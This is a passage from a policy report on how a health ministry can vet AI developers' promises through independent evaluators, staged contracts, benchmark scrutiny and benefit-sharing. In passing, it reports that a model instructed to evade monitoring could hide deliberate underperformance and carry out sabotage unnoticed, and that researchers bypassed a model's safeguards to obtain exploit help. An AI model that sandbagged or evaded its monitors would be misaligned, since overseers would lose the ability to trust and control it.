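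About half the plants, chosen at random, entered a new system. Each was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants under the new system also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, a modest amount compared with how much emissions vary from plant to plant. Most of the reduction came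 from the worst polluters.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool or the repeat checks. But it does show that auditors reported very differently on the same kind of plant when their incentives changed.

### Would it work for AI?

The repeat checks in Gujarat worked because a second technician could measure the same chimney. If the two readings were far apart, the auditor had probably done a poor job or made the number up. AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure most of the things a ministry cares about, and honest evaluators can disagree widely. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times.

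Suppose a dishonest auditor fails a repeat check 60% of the time and an honest one fails 5% of the time. One failed check raises the probability that an auditor is dishonest from 50% to 92%. If honest AI evaluators failed 30% of the time because evaluators disagree about methods, the same failed check would raise it only to 67%. Punishing every disagreement would also teach evaluators to report whatever they expected the next evaluator to report.

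Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that most of the researchers who can evaluate the leading systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Evaluators who don't work for developers have specialities, so a random draw might send SecureBio's biologists to look for sabotage. It might also pick the one firm with a large commercial stake in the result. A developer could also cultivate good relations with all the likely candidates, which would be much harder if the list were long.

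Gujarat's plants also had to let auditors in, while AI developers mostly admit evaluators voluntarily. A developer that was randomly assigned a strict evaluator could refuse access by claiming to be too busy.

The Gujarat system should carry over best to narrow questions whose answers someone else can check. One evaluator could rerun a fifth of another's tests on the same version of a model, or confirm that a developer had completed its safety procedure before a release. The system would be less useful for a judgement such as "the risk of catastrophe is low". We also can't infer from the experiment how biased AI evaluators are now. They publish under their own names for an audience that includes their critics, so they seem much less likely to invent results than to interpret ambiguous ones generously.

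### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main proposals removes some of an evaluator's dependence and leaves the rest.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund that selects and pays | One developer's power over the choice and the fee | Need for access; influence of developers as a group | Someone has to run it and settle who qualifies |
| Assignment by a public body | The developer's choice of evaluator | Need for access; political pressure | Officials need enough expertise to match evaluators to tasks |
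| Cooling-off period before joining a developer | Hope of a job there soon | Fees, access and personal ties | Makes it harder to recruit scarce staff |
| Government institute | Fees and commercial ties | Need for access, unless a law grants it; the government's own interests | Public money, and salaries that must compete with developers' |
| Several evaluators at once | Reliance on one evaluator's judgement | Shared dependence, if the developer picks them all | Repeated work, more staff time and more chances for secrets to leak |

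In Koivula and Tlaie's version of the pooled fund, each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025 by their estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose the assessors, who would move to a different developer after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

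Under this plan, an assessor could anger one developer without losing its income. But Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, start the fund, and an assessor that angered all the contributors might still lose its income. With rotation, a new assessor could also spend much of its term catching up. METR changed its mind several times about what might slow Anthropic's research as it learned more.

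An earlier form of public assignment appeared in a 2024 open letter, in which researchers asked companies to let independent reviewers decide which outsiders got access for safety research, partly so that the companies would not select their own evaluators (DailyAI, *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations*, 2024). This would cost much less than creating a fund, because the reviewers would only have to judge applications. The developer would still have to agree to be bound by their decisions.

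Publicly funding government institutes achieves little if access to models remains voluntary. The UK's institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on national security, as Hatheway explains. A health ministry in another country might also wonder whether an institute would publicise the faults of a company that the institute's government wanted to succeed.

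Using several evaluators is the easiest remedy to adopt now. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects leading developers to do so in the long term. If three evaluators each independently have a 40% chance of finding a fault, at least one will find it 78% of the time. If all three use the same methods, or hope for the same contract, the figure could be close to 40%. It therefore helps that Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR. If both examined the same question with the same access and agreed, a reader could be more confident that the fee had not determined the answer. They currently have different tasks, so nobody can make that comparison.

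Disclosing these dependencies does not remove them, but it takes very little effort. NPR reports that several evaluation organisations have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that includes questions about conflicts of interest. A ministry could refuse to consider any assessment that left those questions unanswered.

### The case for starting now

Developers can reply that the profession critics want does not exist yet. Anthropic notes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. If developers waited for a pooled fund or a public body, they might release several more generations of models with less outside scrutiny than is possible now. The early arrangements also train people, since staff at Faculty who learn to examine a developer from the inside could later do the same work for a regulator. A related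 argument in Fortune (2026) for the FRONTIER Act, an American bill, is that a market for outside verification would draw engineers and auditors into a field whose experts now mostly work for the developers.

This is a good argument for letting Accenture begin, but a weaker one for having Anthropic choose and pay it. Anthropic's planned $1 billion averages $200 million a year, at least four times what Koivula and Tlaie would ask of any one developer, although some of it may not go to evaluations. Anthropic could give part of the money to an independent body to spend, without waiting for its competitors or a government. That body would need time to find staff and write rules, so direct payment might still make sense for the first year or two. After that, the arrangement could be hard to end, because the largest evaluators would have built their businesses around developers' fees.

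The ministry could borrow from Gujarat without waiting for any of this. It could ask the developer to name five qualified evaluators, strike out any with other business at stake, and pick one of the rest at random. The developer would pay the whole fee to a third party before the work began, so it couldn't withhold money over an unwelcome finding. A developer would probably refuse this request from a customer paying $1 a year, but twenty health ministries that wanted the same model could make the request together and share the report.

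## What does moving in stages protect against?

The ministry could accept part of the developer's offer by letting three clinics try the model, then decide about the rest of the country later. Developers also use staged deployment, releasing their most capable models to more users or with more functions over time, but they do it mainly to manage their own risks. In a staged commitment, each side risks more only after someone has checked how the previous step went.

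A developer can stage its deployment carefully and still give the ministry no say. Suppose it offers a new model to ten hospitals in January, studies the results, and offers the model to everyone in March. By then the developer has learned a lot, but the ministry has seen none of the results and may have to send all its patients' records from the first day.

### Splitting a large risk

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling suggested dividing a bargain into steps. He imagined two people who would each give a large sum to the Red Cross if the other did too. Neither wants to pay first, because the other might then not give. If they split the sum into small donations and take turns, neither risks more than one small donation, and both have a reason to keep going.

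Suppose the ministry entrusts the developer with something worth 100. The developer gains 40 by keeping its promise and 100 by defaulting, so it defaults. Now suppose the ministry splits the deal into ten steps worth 10 each and ends the deal after any default. The developer gains 4 by keeping its promise on a step and 10 by defaulting on it. At the start, it can gain 40 by completing all ten steps, but only 10 by defaulting immediately.

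Once only two steps remain, the developer gains more by defaulting than by finishing honestly. Defaulting brings 10, while finishing honestly brings 12 with three steps left but only 8 with two. The developer would do better still to perform the ninth step and default on the tenth, for a total of 14. A ministry that foresees this won't entrust the tenth step, and every earlier step then fails by the same backward reasoning as the promise about patient data. If the ministry doesn't foresee the default, it at least loses 10 instead of 100.

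As before, the argument depends on a known end date. Suppose instead that after each step there is a chance p of another. A developer that always performs can then expect

4 + 4p + 4p² + … = 4/(1 − p).

This is at least 10 when p, the chance of continuing, is at least 0.6, so the developer then has reason to perform. This is the same condition as the earlier one for keeping a promise, with different numbers. The ministry should prefer a contract that either side can renew to one with a fixed final step.

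Even then, the developer's gain from default may grow. Suppose the chance of continuing is 90%, so performing is worth 40. Suppose also that better models make each patient record a fifth more valuable at every step. By the ninth step, the gain from default has risen from 10 to about 43, so the developer defaults. If the ministry foresees this, the deal unwinds from the ninth step just as it did from the tenth. The ministry could hold the gain from default at 10 by entrusting less at each step, but this helps only if the developer still earns as much from performing the smaller steps.

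The ministry is much better off if the steps grow, because the developer then gets more business. If both the 4 and the 10 rise by a fifth at each step, the developer has more to gain from continuing, so a 50% chance of continuing is enough. Once the steps stop growing, the required chance goes back to 60%.

### How fast the stakes should grow

In these examples the ministry knows what the developer would gain from each choice, but in practice it is unsure what kind of developer it is dealing with. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models a long-term partnership in which neither side is sure the other is reliable. The partners jointly choose the stakes, and each then decides whether to cooperate or betray. They start small and raise the stakes as they learn about each other. Watson's later paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that unreliable partners reveal themselves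 quickly in the most efficient arrangements, and that two reliable partners can build up cooperation however pessimistic they were at first.

Moving in stages works because a party that would not benefit from long-term cooperation may cheat early, while the stakes are low, according to a research summary on Grantome, a database of grants. The summary gives treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals as examples, since states rarely make huge agreements of this kind quickly.

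An opportunist will cheat early only if cheating later wouldn't bring much more. Suppose the first step is worth 10 to a cheater, and the opportunist thinks there is an even chance that the ministry will go on to a second and final step. If the second step is worth 11, cheating now brings 10, while performing now and cheating later brings an average of 4 plus half of 11, or 9.5. The opportunist therefore cheats now, and the ministry finds out while little is at stake. If the second step is worth 50, waiting brings an average of 29, so the opportunist performs the first step. A ministry that went straight from a trial in one clinic to handing over the national archive would therefore learn almost nothing from the trial.

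*Starting Small* has a similar condition. It reports an experiment in which pairs of players chose twice whether to cooperate. The hypothesis was that a small start would encourage cooperation if the second stage was larger than the first, but not too much larger.

A steep increase in stakes does have an advantage, because the prospect of a large later step gives even an opportunist a reason to behave well now. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* compares equal stakes with three schedules that start small and grow at different speeds. A smaller start gives a stronger incentive to build a good reputation. With a steep increase, the ministry would therefore get better conduct during the trial but weaker evidence of how the developer would behave afterwards. It should prefer gradual increases because it can't recover patient records that a developer has misused.

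After three good months, both sides will probably want to skip ahead to later stages. An opportunist that expects this has a reason to wait before cheating, so the possibility of renegotiation makes the early stages less revealing. In Watson's work, unreliable partners reveal themselves more slowly when the plan must pass a strict test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate it.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

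In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, outside researchers studied how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it, and other groups built similar models. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It decided on each release itself by weighing several considerations, and it had set no pass mark in advance. It couldn't reverse a release, since anyone could copy the weights once it had published them.

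In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because it was so much more capable than the previous model. Anthropic staged the release instead, keeping the model on servers under its control and giving about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it wanted users eventually to be able to deploy models of this class safely and at scale.

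By 22 May the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but fixing them was much slower. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, so more fixes were on the way, but the first stage had clearly shown that finding flaws was no longer the hard part.

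Anthropic said it had to develop much stronger safeguards against misuse before general release, so this finding did not determine when the public would get the model. On 2 June it announced that about 150 more organisations could join Project Glasswing if they met its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards needed for general release.

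Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public seven days later. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with added safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that an Anthropic manager cited internal evaluations and adversarial testing by people inside and outside the company. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so the work was probably well advanced on 2 June. But Anthropic had not published a test that outsiders could have used to tell when the safeguards were good enough.

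The US government soon disagreed with Anthropic's decision. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both new models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including competitors', could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2, a later version with fewer restrictions, was still available only to vetted organisations in November.

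Anthropic could reverse the release because it ran the model on servers it controlled, unlike OpenAI with GPT-2. But a foreign health ministry using Fable 5 would have lost access for almost three weeks because of a dispute between American companies and the American government. Anthropic has since promised to give the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, which gives the government, but not foreign customers, more influence over the next release. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, from the law firm Steptoe, recommends against letting anything critical depend on a single model.

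### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks without human help. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then tightened security, paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements and planned tests by government agencies and outside organisations.

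Over the next 25 days OpenAI learned enough to conclude that Astra did meet the threshold. While trying to exploit 20 recent flaws in browser software, the model discovered two others that nobody had known about. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol targeted surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra.

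OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. A careful outsider might have agreed with the decision to release Astra, but OpenAI made that decision itself.

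OpenAI gave Astra first to vetted organisations in its Daybreak programme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that most paying customers were to follow, while users on the free and cheapest plans would not get the model. OpenAI described the wait as a matter of days and did not make it depend on what the first group found. When customers complained, Altman apologised and said he wanted to get the model to everyone as quickly as possible, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. A delay of a few days can help a company cope with demand, but it leaves little time to learn anything that might stop the release.

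OpenAI was more cautious with Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions, giving them to a small group of testers and planning to extend them to more defenders later. On 5 November it launched *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes it as a version of Astra.

In all three cases, the developer chose who got access and when, and it mostly studied dangers to the public, such as spam or cyberattacks. Customers could benefit from this work, but none of the stages tested whether the developer would keep a promise to them.

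### What an if-then commitment needs

Developers can tie their stages to conditions they publish in advance, as Anthropic did in its original safety policy. These if-then commitments tie protections to a model's abilities. Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of that policy, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on such a rule, because those who think it is far off expect to do little more than run the tests.

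The rule needs a trigger that someone can measure. In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model that could coach a person with no special expertise through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests setting the threshold at a chance of success above 10% for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so testers give the model easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the trigger, but one that passes may still be harmless, so the developer has to decide how early to act. Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer by acting when tests suggest the ability is near. OpenAI did this in August by responding before it was sure Astra was at the Critical level.

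The response must also be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether it has happened. In Karnofsky's example, the developer may offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it can't do both, it may not deploy or even keep the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce the risk, which leaves much more to judgement.

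Someone has to judge whether the trigger and the response have been met. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards and management makes the final decision. Karnofsky suggests asking a team of attackers, possibly from outside the company, to approve the safeguards only if it can't break them. An independent judge matters most when the developer has already announced a release date. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the government overruled Anthropic's judgement.

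The parties also need a rule for changing the commitment. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause that frees a developer if a less careful competitor is close to building a more capable model. The clause is reasonable, but the developer usually decides when it applies, and may also rewrite the commitment, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A customer would at least want notice and time to leave before a change took effect.

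Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he argues for regulation in the long run. He also thinks if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents. The ministry faces both kinds of danger. Handing over an archive is a single event, which a rule can forbid until certain conditions hold. Dependence on the developer grows a little each month, and nobody may notice when the clinics can no longer manage without the model. The ministry has to find a way to measure this dependence, for instance by having the clinics work without the model for a week.

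### An agreement for the health ministry

A staged agreement for the ministry might let the developer hold each patient's record for at most a day and define a "dangerous" answer as one that could seriously harm a patient if a doctor followed it.

| Stage | Cases | Test before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Invented patients | 300 | Doctors find no dangerous answers |
| Three clinics | 3,000 | No dangerous answers; an auditor confirms that the developer deletes records on time |
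| One province | 30,000 | The same, and the clinics work for a week without the model |
| Whole country | 300,000 a year | The ministry repeats the checks every year |

If a model gives no dangerous answers in n cases, the ministry can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. After 300 clean cases, the limit is 1%, so the next 3,000 cases would produce at most about 30 dangerous answers, which doctors could watch for. If those 3,000 are also clean, the limit falls to 0.1%, and the next 30,000 cases would also produce at most about 30. Each stage can therefore be ten times as large as the last while the plausible worst case stays at about 30 dangerous answers.

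A few dangerous answers don't have to end the project. The ministry could repeat the stage after the developer fixed the fault, or expand more slowly. The calculation assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones and that the model stays the same. If the developer changes the model, the ministry should test it on invented patients again.

These tests are good at finding ordinary faults. They can't detect a developer that plans to behave well until the stakes are higher, so the ministry also has to limit what the developer could gain by waiting.

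#### Records that pile up

In the ten-step example, the developer could take only 10 by defaulting. But if the deliveries were patient records and the developer kept them all, it would hold records worth 50 by the fifth step. With a 90% chance of continuing, performing is worth only 40, so the developer would have reason to default. Splitting the archive into ten deliveries would delay the breach without making it much smaller.

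The developer has to delete each batch before it receives the next, and the ministry should never send the whole archive. Deletion can't undo training that has already happened, so the ministry would ideally also use hardware attestation, with chips that release records only to an approved program.

The ministry should check the standard terms before it chooses a model. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. A developer that kept the clinics' records that long would hold about 30 times as much data as the proposed agreement allows. Anthropic also describes an alternative, automatic monitoring of data stored in the customer's own systems, which would suit the ministry much better.

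#### The right to stop

Each new stage should begin only if the ministry agrees in writing, so that missing a deadline does not commit it to anything. The ministry should be able to stop at any stage without penalty. The developer would then keep the existing service running at the same price for six months while the clinics returned to their old methods. A government order could still cut the service off overnight, so the week without the model should come before national use.

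Three doctors could judge the medical tests, one named by the ministry, one by the developer and one by a teaching hospital. If they couldn't agree within a month, the project would stay at its current stage. The ministry and the developer would both have to approve any change to the tests, with 90 days' notice, and no change could loosen the rules for records the developer already held.

The ministry's leverage may shrink after it signs, so it should get the price limit, the right to stop and the help with leaving in the first stage, and make its own largest concessions last. The developer could also add to a deposit at each stage, so that both sides have more at risk.

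A developer may accept this arrangement more readily than a large deposit at the start. It would get less bad publicity if the model failed in three clinics than across a country, and the early stages require little of it. If the developer insists on the full archive before any trial, the ministry should ask why it needs the archive so soon.

Going slowly can also harm patients. If nationwide use would prevent 100 deaths a year, three trial stages of three months each could mean up to 75 more deaths. The ministry could shorten the delay by finishing the tests on invented patients in a few days and including more clinics in the trials, since the medical tests depend on the number of cases rather than the number of months. Skipping the deletion check or the week without the model would save much less time, and the ministry needs both steps to stay able to leave.

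## How can promised benefits be tested?

Moving in stages limits what the ministry can lose, but the ministry also needs to know whether it is gaining anything. Developers make three kinds of claim about benefits. A capability claim is that the system can do something, such as read a cervical smear as accurately as a specialist. An outcome claim is that using the system will improve the customer's results, so that fewer women die of cervical cancer. A distribution claim is that the customer will receive a share of the gains.

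Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A model might read smears perfectly in a country where women with bad results can't reach a surgeon. Deaths might fall and the developer might earn a fortune from what it learned, without the ministry receiving any of the money. The ministry therefore needs a test of the model to check the first claim, a comparison with what would have happened anyway to check the second, and a contract and accounts to check the third.

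### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle-like computer games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the goal. People can solve all of them. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation that runs the test reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness that works the same way for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features designed by the model's developer. Testers can also vary how much the model reasons before it acts. The table gives scores and total costs for three of the six settings.

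| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Each headline score is the best result under its harness. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra did much better with OpenAI's features than at maximum effort without them.

OpenAI argued for its own set-up in July, before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. The argument is fair, because customers who will have those features want to know what the model can do with them. ARC Prize now reports both scores, but uses the Standard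 harness to compare companies.

Comparisons can mislead when they mix scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. Many reports then compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made the same mistake.

The ministry should ask for a score from the software its clinics will use, along with the model version, reasoning setting and cost. It should also ask which people the model was compared with. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but that baseline is the median for members of the public who completed the level. It leaves out people who failed, and ARC Prize didn't select anyone for skill at puzzles. A claim that a model "beats doctors" could also depend on which doctors took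 part. A high score on games with fixed rules is very indirect evidence about a clinic, and ARC Prize itself says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

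About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so outsiders can verify these easily. Experts have to read the manuscripts to verify the rest, which can be very hard. A mathematician describes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) how a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

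OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

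Confirmation of the unformalized results has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. In late November, experts had still not verified one of the best-known results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim as saying that the result had simplified his work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, and some to contain possibly serious errors.

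The advisory group that OpenAI had consulted had not endorsed OpenAI's math results, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described them as "confirmed" by the group, so some readers may have thought that experts had approved them.

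#### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that this statement is the one people care about. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this check for the October results.

A Lean proof does not always match the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

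A later dispute concerned OpenAI's announcement on 26 October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI described this as part of a problem that carries a $1 million prize. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the Lean code establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official problem description says is not enough by itself. If the critic is right, the proof could pass every check and still not support the announcement.

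Even a correct proof of the right statement shows only that the model succeeded once. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open research problems and claimed at least some progress on roughly 9% of them. That is a remarkable rate, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the number of attempts. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show where the model is weak.

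OpenAI also told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland says people should treat this as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the papers, according to Leech and colleagues. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the Hodge proof and a prominent result related to the Riemann hypothesis did not follow the standard procedure. These two results are therefore poor evidence of what an ordinary customer could get from the model in three hours.

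A success rate of 9% is useful when failures are easy to discard. A mathematician can run 4,000 attempted proofs through the proof checker Lean and keep the ones that pass. A doctor can't check 4,000 suggested diagnoses this way, so the ministry needs to know how often the model is wrong and how much work it takes to find the errors.

### From more work to better results

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. With the largest increase in coding activity, a team that used to make 1,000 code changes and 10 releases a year would now make 2,800 changes and 13 releases.

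A developer could reasonably reply that 30% more releases is a large gain, and some of the extra code may improve products in ways that a count of releases misses. But a company that bought the tool expecting almost three times as much finished software would be disappointed. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade someone to use it, and faster coding may not speed up those steps much.

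The same thing could happen in the clinics. The model might draft three times as many referral letters while the country's few surgeons operate on the same number of women. The developer will probably want to report the number of letters, because its own software can count them. The ministry should choose its measure of success before the trial starts. Deaths from cervical cancer would take years to change, so the ministry might use the share of women with an abnormal smear who receive treatment within 60 days.

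#### Baselines and controlled trials

A baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the model. Suppose the average wait in clinics that use the model falls from 60 minutes to 48 in a year when the ministry also hires nurses. If the average wait in clinics without the model falls from 60 minutes to 51 that year, the model probably saved about three of the 12 minutes the developer might claim.

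Even those three minutes might have another cause. If the clinics that volunteered to use the model had the best managers, their waits might have fallen faster anyway. The ministry can deal with this by running a randomised controlled trial. It might take 40 clinics in the first province, give the model to 20 of them at random and let the other 20 wait six months. Good managers are as likely to be in one group as in the other, so a large difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to management. With only three clinics, luck could easily produce the whole difference.

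A staged rollout makes it fairly easy to compare clinics with and without the model, since some clinics have to wait in any case. The ministry should give the model to whole clinics rather than to individual patients, because a doctor who learns something from the model may apply it to all their patients. Someone other than the developer should collect the results.

Asking the doctors whether the model helps can't replace testing whether it does. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current ones, but people may still misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

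### Credit for earlier work

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*.

Both accounts could be true, since Claude may have added something important to what the group knew. To find out, an outsider would need dated records of what the group had discovered, what it had shared with Claude and what Claude had produced. Researchers could also give the same version of the model the same task without the group's findings. If it reached the same result, that would support Anthropic's claim, unless the model had learned the findings during training.

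Developers have overstated discoveries before. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that he had labeled them "open" only because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Finding those papers was still useful, and finding an overlooked treatment would be useful to the ministry, but neither would be a new discovery.

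OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that attribution should honestly reflect how a result came about, and that claiming human authorship for an AI system's proof would be misleading. This principle is sensible, but it doesn't settle who supplied the ideas. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

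The ministry could end up in the Copenhagen group's position. Its doctors might notice an unusual pattern in a disease, discuss it with the model for months, and then read that the developer had discovered it. They should seal a dated record of what they know before they share it, for example by publishing a hash of their notes.

### Who receives the gains?

Even if everyone agrees on who made a discovery, the ministry gets no money unless somebody has an obligation to pay it. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, is one of the best-known proposals for sharing the gains from AI. A developer would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became so large that only AI transforming the economy could explain them.

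Under the illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It owes 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world product, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. If world product were $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $50 billion would pay nothing, one with $500 billion would pay $4 billion, and one with $3 trillion would pay $409 billion.

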